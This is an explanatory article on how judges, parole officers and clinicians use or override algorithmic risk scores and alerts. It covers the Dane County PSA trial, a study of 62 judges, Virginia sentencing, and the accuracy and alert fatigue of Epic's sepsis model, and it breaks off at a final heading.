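D'Amour points out that two observable changes, in the number of people released and in the number who offend, are enough to calculate how many false positives are avoided for each additional offence. If advice led to 20 more releases and 5 more offences, there would be 15 fewer false positives (people detained who would not have offended), or three for each additional offence. In lending, a default costs the lender money, while a mistaken refusal mainly hurts the applicant and never appears in the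 lender's accounts.

The researchers can use the same approach to study overrides, because they know what the tool recommended in every case, including those where the judge never saw the recommendation. They can look only at cases where the tool recommended the harsher option, so that every lenient decision departs from the recommendation. Comparing the correct lenient decisions made with and without seeing the recommendation shows whether seeing it made the judge better at departing from it. The result is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show whether any particular override was right.

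The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The advice affects the defendant only through the decision.** This fails if a judge tells a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaves more carefully as a result.
- **Advice in one case does not affect decisions in others.** A judge who learns from the tool may carry the lesson over to cases without a printout.
- **What a person would do after the lenient decision determines which decision was correct.** Someone who would miss court with or without cash bail counts as correctly given bail, even though the bail achieves nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that considering both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

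A trial like this is less informative about what would happen if the tool decided alone. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the judge released 100 people whom the tool would have detained, and 30 of them offended. The tool would have wrongly detained the other 70, so it would have made 40 more errors than the judge on this group. The judge also detained 80 people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows how many of them would have offended. If all 80 would have, the tool makes 120 more errors than the judge in total. If none would have, it makes 40 fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow such a range by combining data from both groups, but they can't reduce it to a single number without further assumptions. A range can still show whether the judge or the tool makes fewer errors, provided it doesn't include zero. If the judge had detained only 30 people whom the tool would have released,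 the tool would have made between 10 and 70 more errors.

### Comparing decision-makers at the same release rate

Many courts will never run a randomised trial, but some assign cases to judges almost at random, depending on who is on shift. If some judges are stricter than others, the lenient judges' cases provide some of the outcomes missing from the strict judges' cases.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls one version of this idea "contraction", and Kleinberg and colleagues used the same logic in New York. They began with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges. The algorithm then chose which of them to detain, riskiest first, until the release rate matched that of the next most lenient fifth. Because the algorithm detained only people who had been released, their outcomes were already known. The stricter judges' extra detentions had reduced missed court dates by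 9.9%, and the algorithm's choices would have reduced them by 20.1%.

However, the algorithm in this comparison starts from a pool that lenient judges have already screened. If those judges are unusually good at using information the algorithm lacks, some of the algorithm's apparent advantage is due to their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that this did not explain their results.

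*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what would happen if the tool alone chose whom to release. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and counts a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill, so the study compares each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the tool would have if it released the same share of defendants. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, but releases fewer than it recommends, may override it often and still have the same misconduct rate in this comparison.

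The calculation has three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. **Estimate what would happen if everyone below a cut-off went free.** Suppose 80% of defendants have risk scores at or below some cut-off. Among these defendants, one judge releases 85% and sees misconduct in 14% of those released. A second releases 90% and sees 15%, and a third releases 95% and sees 16%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 17%.
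2. **Repeat this for other cut-offs.** The result is a curve showing the tool's misconduct rate at each overall release rate.
3. **Compare each judge with the curve.** A judge who releases 80% of all defendants and sees 19% misconduct is doing two percentage points worse than the tool would.

If we counted only the low-scoring defendants who were released, the tool's misconduct rate would be about 15%, and the judge would seem to do four points worse. Half of that gap would come from selective labels. Without the random assignment, researchers could learn very little from the data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have, the share of judges doing worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%.

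The method does not require the judges to be equally skilled, but the line in the first step has to be roughly right. If the most lenient judges are also unusually bad at spotting risk, the line will be too steep, which makes the tool look worse than it is and the judges look better. This is less of a problem where some judges already release nearly everyone below the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the line in several ways, and when they used it only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest.

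The researchers also had to assume that judges were trying to prevent the misconduct being measured. A judge who worries mainly about violence may tolerate missed court dates and so look unskilled. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. Their finding that most of the judges did worse than the tool therefore doesn't seem to depend on which outcome they chose, though a goal the data don't cover could still matter. Most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones were doing well.

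This comparison measures judges who see the tool's advice against the tool alone, while the randomised trial compares judges who see the advice with judges who don't. A judge could do worse than the tool and still gain from its advice, as the radiologists reading knee scans did.

### When people change as they use the tool

People may use a tool differently in the sixth month than on the first day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this possibility.

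Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a single average would combine. Suppose that in month six of a trial, doctors who have never had a tool are right in 70% of cases, doctors who have just received it are right in 80%, and doctors who have had it from the start are right in 76%. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, and habituation reduces that gain by 4. If doctors who had the tool until this month are right in 67% of cases without it, using it has also lowered their unaided accuracy by 3 points, which Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect.

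Randomising case by case makes these effects hard to separate. Each doctor sees the advice in only some cases, so habits form more slowly than if the hospital used the tool for everyone. Doctors also decide the cases without advice after they have learned from the tool or come to rely on it. The Dane County trial randomised this way, and Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to reduce concern about carry-over between cases. An earlier test by Imai and colleagues found no sign of carry-over, but it may have been too weak to detect it.

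Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. The design gives less precise estimates from the same number of decisions. It also requires at least ten decision-makers for a trial with five periods, whereas the Dane County trial had one judge.

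## Do judges decide better with a risk score?

Much of the early optimism about risk scores in court came from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail in New York. In their simulations, an algorithm deciding alone cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mostly means missed court dates.

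The simulations also suggested that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their habits but applied them consistently.

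However, none of those judges saw the algorithm's advice. The simulations estimate what would happen if software made the decision, but courts that adopted risk tools left the decision with the judge. Rambachan's 2024 reanalysis of the New York data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, found a less clear benefit even from letting software decide alone. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions where they made such mistakes clearly improved outcomes, but whether replacing every decision helped depended on how one weighs preventing crime against keeping people out of jail.

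### How the PSA scores a defendant

The first randomised field trial tested the PSA, a much simpler tool than the New York algorithm. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use it statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

Each of the PSA's three predictions uses a different subset of the nine factors. APPR lists four factors for missed court dates: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, missed court dates in the past two years, and missed court dates before that. The new-arrest score uses seven, including age and any past sentence to incarceration. The violence flag depends on the current charge, any pending charge and past convictions, with an extra point for people aged 20 or younger whose current charge is violent. The points range from 0 to 7 for missed court dates, 0 to 13 for new arrests and 0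 to 7 for violence, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

Take a 21-year-old arrested for theft who has another case pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The PSA's scoring sheet gives these points:

| | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Pending case | 1 | 3 | 1 |
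| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **Score of 4** | **Score of 5** | **No flag** |

A 23-year-old with the same record would have 5 points instead of 7 for the risk of a new arrest, and a score of 4 instead of 5. The person's job, home and family do not affect the score.

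How harsh the advice is depends on the local rule for turning scores into recommendations. In an example from an APPR leaflet for local courts, a defendant who scores 5 for missing court and 6 for a new arrest goes home under pretrial supervision. In Dane County, high scores could lead to a recommendation of cash bail.

Other tools differ more in where they came from than in how they calculate a score. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Age accounted for 58% of a COMPAS score in one analysis, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group. The LSI-R, which courts and probation services use in many countries, grew out of clinical psychology. Pennsylvania's parole board uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. This was the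 only machine learning tool in use that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave court commissioners, the judicial officers who decide bail there, a PSA printout in a randomly chosen half of eligible bail hearings. The advice could matter in close cases. In one hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the defendant had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of which partly involved an alleged assault on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

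Ben-Michael and colleagues published interim results in *PNAS* in September 2025, covering 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Without the printout, the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Where the judge departed from the recommendation, it was usually to be more lenient, so following every recommendation in the cases with a printout would have added 92 cash bail orders, about one for every ten defendants.

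The advice did not make the judge detectably more accurate. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if a person given a signature bond was arrested for a new crime, or if a person given cash bail would not have been arrested for one on a signature bond. Neither kind of error changed significantly, overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. Seeing the PSA's recommendation also did not make the judge significantly better at deciding when to depart from it, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it recommended a signature bond.

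The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judge, imposing more needless cash bail, but not necessarily less accurate. Whether its decisions would have been worse overall depends on how much a needless bail order matters compared with a release that leads to a new crime. The judge was clearly better if the needless bail order matters at least 1.78 times as much. Below that the comparison was inconclusive, and the data didn't clearly favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried.

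Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether showing the judge the PSA only in certain cases would have helped. The best rule they found was to show it only when the violence flag was present and both other scores were fairly high. That rule lowered the estimated error rate by only about one percentage point.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed needless cash bail far more often than the judge did. Current models are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do. But any model limited to those inputs would still lack whatever else the judge hears about a defendant.

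*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which the county already had when the interim analysis appeared in the journal. Seeing the PSA moved commissioners' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it. Missed court dates, violence, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

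Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores.

The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, low cash bail. If the advice changed six decisions in every 100, and one in 20 of those people responded to the change, it would affect the behaviour of three people in every 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect. But this can't explain why the judge's accuracy didn't improve, because the accuracy measure depends on whether the judge chose the right people for cash bail, not on whether the bail worked.

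Before the results of its randomized trial were available, Dane County decided to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county manager, announced the change in a memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Sixty-two judges and the tool they overrode

The larger study, by Angelova and colleagues, took place in a mid-Atlantic city with a different tool. The city developed the tool using data on local defendants and has updated it several times. Like the PSA, it adds up points, and it shows judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommends detention when the new-crime score is 6, as it was for about 16% of defendants.

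Judges there usually decide from a written report before they speak to the defendant or the lawyers. They then announce the decision at a video hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

These overrides made decisions worse on average. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same share of defendants to release. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. Using the tool's ranking would prevent about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates as offences.

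They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random. Random release should produce about the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, which they estimate at 14.7%. Among the 83% of defendants whom the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% had they been released, so the judges were detaining safer people than they let go. This result is fragile because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and a one-point change would move the 9% by about six points. The evidence that most judges did worse than the tool is considerably stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

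### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others. A judge's performance relative to the tool in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so to learn what set the better ones apart, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely doing worse than the tool with all the others. The weaker group's misconduct rates were 3.5 points above the tool's, while the others' were about 1.5 points below it on average.

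The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among the eight characteristics tested, so it could be a coincidence.

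The main difference seems to be that using private information, meaning anything beyond the tool's inputs, improved the better judges' decisions and worsened the weaker judges'. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The predicted decisions led to almost identical misconduct rates for the two groups, slightly worse than the tool's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' led to more.

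The written reports show that the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither was strongly related to risk. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

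Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking news. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The judges had usually played no part in the earlier release, and the arrest gave them almost no information about the defendants in front of them.

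The better judges' advantage may not come entirely from better predictions. They set money bail about 10 percentage points less often and were more likely to require supervision, or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, these judges would get better results even if they were no better at recognising who was risky. That improvement would still appear in the study's results as predictive skill.

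In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used competitive partisan elections to test whether judges use the tool more carefully when the public is watching. Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the pressure apparently didn't make judges better at telling when the advice to detain was right.

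### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Dane County judge was better than the PSA at avoiding needless bail, while most of the 62 judges did worse than the tool they were compared with. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the local rule about when to recommend cash bail. Angelova and colleagues tested how well their tool ranked defendants, and set its release rate to match each judge's.

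The same tool can come out worse in the first kind of comparison and better in the second. Suppose, for example, that 250 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released.

| Who decides | Released | Released and offended | Detained but would not have offended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 800 | 180 | 130 | 310 |
| Tool, using its own threshold | 650 | 120 | 220 | 340 |
| Tool, releasing as many people as the judge | 800 | 165 | 115 | 280 |

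With its own threshold, the tool detains 150 more people than the judge and makes 30 more errors. With the threshold set to release as many people as the judge does, it makes 30 fewer errors than the judge. A court with a tool like this could keep the ranking and change the threshold. In Dane County that might not have helped much, because the PSA's ranking was also weak there.

The threshold explains only part of the disagreement, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and the judges released 83%. Following every recommendation would have left the release rate almost unchanged but lowered the estimated misconduct rate from 15.9% to 13.8%. The tool would probably have outperformed the average judge even with its own threshold.

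The rest of the gap may come from differences between the courts. The mid-Atlantic tool used local data, while the PSA was designed to work anywhere. The Dane County judge could hear arguments from both sides, as in the hearing over the $300 bail, whereas the other city's judges mostly decided from paperwork. The interim Dane County analysis also covers only one judge, and if one in ten judges can outperform a decent tool, that judge may happen to be one of them.

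### Sentencing and parole

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. Its legislature had voted to abolish parole in 1994 and wanted prison space for violent offenders serving longer terms, according to *Assessing Risk*. The scoring tool recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk drug and property offenders. In 2016, 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk, according to *Judging Risk*.

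Judges using Virginia's risk assessment tool often disagreed with its advice. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they overrode 57% of recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Those figures come from the main study of the tool, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024). They found that the scores led to shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores. But they could not detect any improvement in public safety or any overall reduction in incarceration, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

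Age accounts for part of this result. Young defendants received high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often gave them leniency anyway. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy, so these overrides may reflect a view about just punishment rather than a mistake about risk. Even with this leniency, the tool raised young defendants' sentences relative to other people's, according to another version of the study in the AI Incident Database.

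Judges were also more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white rather than Black. Statewide, this did not change the racial gap in sentencing, which was already large, but the gap grew in the courts that used risk assessment most. The Equal Justice Initiative reports that Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent white defendants, and that their sentences were 17% longer.

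Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, with slightly more reoffending. That is close to what the legislature wanted, but Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a later analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The analysis found that a recommendation for an alternative sentence made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because harsher sentences for people with high scores could have offset the gains. The Tulane researchers also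 found that racial bias persisted.

Overrides look better in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole supervision in Georgia. A tool recommended standard, high or specialised supervision based on a score from 1 to 10, and the parole officer could choose another level. Of 8,352 people with scores near the cut-offs between levels, officers gave 1,254 stricter supervision than the tool recommended and 941 looser supervision. Over three years, police rearrested 55% of those supervised more strictly than recommended, 63% of those supervised more loosely, and 62% of those whose officer followed the tool.

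The researchers treated the assignment of parolees to officers as random and used it to estimate the effects of overrides. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while looser ones had no significant effect on it and saved resources. The first result may show only that closer supervision works. To show that officers recognised risks the score had missed, the study would need to compare the parolees they chose for extra supervision with similar parolees given it at random.

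### The promise and the results

The mid-Atlantic study is the most directly comparable to the New York simulations. Letting the tool rank defendants at the judges' own release rates would have reduced misconduct by about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also built an algorithm like the one in the New York study, which would have lowered the misconduct rate by a further 0.4 points, for a total reduction of roughly 18%. This is substantial but smaller than the 24.7% reduction in New York, and both estimates assume that software makes the decision.

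When judges kept the final say, the gains mostly did not appear. Studies found no change in outcomes in Dane County and no detectable benefit for public safety in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. Advice can change what judges do, as Albright found in Kentucky. Improving outcomes is harder, because the advice has to change the right decisions and those decisions have to affect what defendants do.

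Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their 2026 review that this research comes overwhelmingly from the United States. They describe the Dane County trial as the first randomised field trial of risk scores for judges. American bail judges may decide a case within minutes, rely on cash bail and face re-election. Judges elsewhere who have more time, different options and no elections might use the same scores quite differently.

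## Why do clinicians dismiss so many alerts, and what does it cost?

Hospital software interrupts clinicians while they are doing something else, whereas a judge sees a risk score once, at a hearing about the person it describes. When a doctor orders ibuprofen, for example, the software may compare the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, kidney function and genes. If a rule matches, a warning opens, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. An alert about a deteriorating patient, such as Epic's sepsis alert, appears when a regularly updated score crosses a threshold, even if nobody has placed an order.

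In many hospitals, clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. This is often the right decision, because most of the alerts are false or irrelevant.

### Six false alerts for every true one

In late 2024, three hospitals near Boston ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently for eleven weeks, so nobody's reaction to an alert could affect the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, meaning that it flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis. Its specificity was 87.6%, meaning that it gave no alert in 87.6% of the others. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

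| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

About one in seven flagged patients had sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. If only 1% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 20 false alerts for every true one.

This calculation counts each patient once, but clinicians may get several alerts about the same patient. The researchers therefore also checked whether each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. If checking an alert took five minutes, staff would spend about two hours on alerts for each true one. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts, but when the researchers simulated eight hours of muting,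 the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alerts muted later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

A hospital can raise the alert threshold, but it will then miss more patients. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of the index at Yale New Haven. When the threshold was raised from 41 to 54, the share of alerts that were right rose from 6% to 14%, but the share of cases caught fell from 50% to 24%.

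### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Drug alerts have a similar problem, because many patients take a risky combination of drugs without coming to harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites an older study in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) puts override rates for medication alerts above 90% in some cases.

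Recent studies of particular alerts show that averages can hide large differences between types of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital with three levels of prescription alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Across all of the roughly 124,000 alerts, 67% of the prescriptions went ahead, which is far from the rate at any of the three levels. More serious problems triggered stricter alerts, but part of the difference presumably comes from how hard the software made it to continue.

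Some patients carry a gene variant that makes them slow to break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about such patients. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. The rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had used this type of painkiller before, but only 4% of the other 949. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken the drug without trouble has a reason to override, although some side effects take years to appear.

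Clinicians may also override an alert because they aren't ready to act on it yet. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of alerts that recommended treating high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of them may not have followed through, but these are sensible things to do before changing someone's medication.

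### Justified and harmful overrides

Separating good overrides from bad ones requires reviewing the cases. McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University did this for 487 alerts about drugs prescribed to patients with acute kidney injury, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* (2011). Doctors initially overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours.

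Reviewers decided that 20% of the alerts should not have appeared and that 17% of the doctors' responses were inappropriate. Even if all of those inappropriate responses were overrides, about four out of five overrides would still have been acceptable. These judgments are uncertain, since the reviewers initially agreed on only 78% of the responses. The study didn't measure whether the inappropriate responses harmed anyone. When doctors changed a drug before the patient went home, they took a median of 13 hours, a delay that could matter for a patient with failing kidneys.

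An alert can also be factually correct but not worth acting on. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists judged the content of most alerts appropriate but many of the alerts irrelevant to the patient. The 2025 review of drug alerts describes a more extreme case at an academic hospital, where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review classed as clinically insignificant.

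Clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may miss the few that matter, a problem usually called alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described not noticing alerts or dismissing them after a glance, and others the effort of working out what an alert meant. A doctor who struggles through every alert may be just as tired of them as one who ignores them all, but won't have a high override rate.

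*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports a survey about a sepsis pop-up alert at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 50 complained of alert fatigue. Among the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 75% said the alert appeared for patients without sepsis, and 69% said it appeared for patients already getting treatment. Only 14% of trainees responded, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to reply. Still, accuracy figures can miss the problem of alerts for patients already in treatment, because an alert may count as correct even if the patient is already on antibiotics.

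### Epic's sepsis model

That problem affected the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged nearly one patient in five but caught only a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

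Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict cases that clinicians were already catching, and it used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, so the model got no credit for flagging sepsis that clinicians had already acted on.

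Epic told Becker's that it started developing a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results came out. It released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can now tune the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 2 did better in all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

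The new model still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If each alert is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

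Patel and colleagues pooled the published evaluations of Epic's tools and found an AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with results from individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. All the sepsis studies evaluated the original version, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to version 2. An Epic spokesperson made a similar point to TechTarget about the meta-analysis as a whole. The figure is still relevant because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the original version in August 2025, when 731 hospitals were using version 2.

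None of these studies shows whether the alerts help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examines outcomes in one health system after clinicians began to see the model's output in August 2024. The researchers used 86,884 earlier hospital stays to predict what would have happened without the model in the 14,254 stays that followed. They predicted that 1.82% of patients would die in hospital, but 1.21% did. Clinicians also gave antibiotics in fewer stays than predicted (43.5% rather than 47.0%).

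The alerts alone are unlikely to have cut deaths by a third. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, patients with sepsis accounted for 46% of hospital deaths. If the proportion was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent about 70% of deaths among patients with sepsis. The period with the alerts also lasted only four months. The researchers' prediction could adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for other changes during that period, such as a change in staffing.

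The study does avoid one common problem by counting deaths among all inpatients, not just those coded as having sepsis. Hospitals may code more patients as having sepsis after an AI system goes live. If the newly coded patients are less ill, the death rate among "sepsis patients" will fall even if nobody gets better care. In *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026), the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.6% to 4.5% after the system went live, while the share identified as sepsis by a separate measure stayed at 9.2%.

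### TREWS and earlier treatment

Clinicians paid much more attention to a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Five Johns Hopkins hospitals used it to screen 469,419 patient visits between 2018 and 2020. It flagged 6.7% of visits, including 82% of those with sepsis, and gave about three false alerts for every true one. Clinicians opened and assessed 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours. When a clinician confirmed an alert within that time, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or didn't assess it.

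But nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly. A patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure is likely to get both a fast confirmation and fast antibiotics, even if the alert adds nothing. Part of the gap is also built into the comparison, because a doctor who has just decided that a patient doesn't have sepsis has little reason to order antibiotics for it. A later study also linked prompt confirmation to lower mortality, but Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, judged it to be at serious risk of bias for similar reasons. The TREWS data show that busy clinicians will engage with nearly all of a system's alerts, but they can't show how much of the faster treatment the alerts caused.

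Randomised trials give better evidence about cause, and their results are mixed. In one that Taj and colleagues reviewed, 598 emergency patients with sepsis got either standard care or an alert that also went to a pharmacist. The alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 1.6 more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* suggests that the software was the original Epic model. If so, a model with a poor record on accuracy may still have helped, perhaps because the pharmacist could act on the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) summarises a trial of a septic-shock alert that found almost no difference in early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%).

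### How to read an override rate

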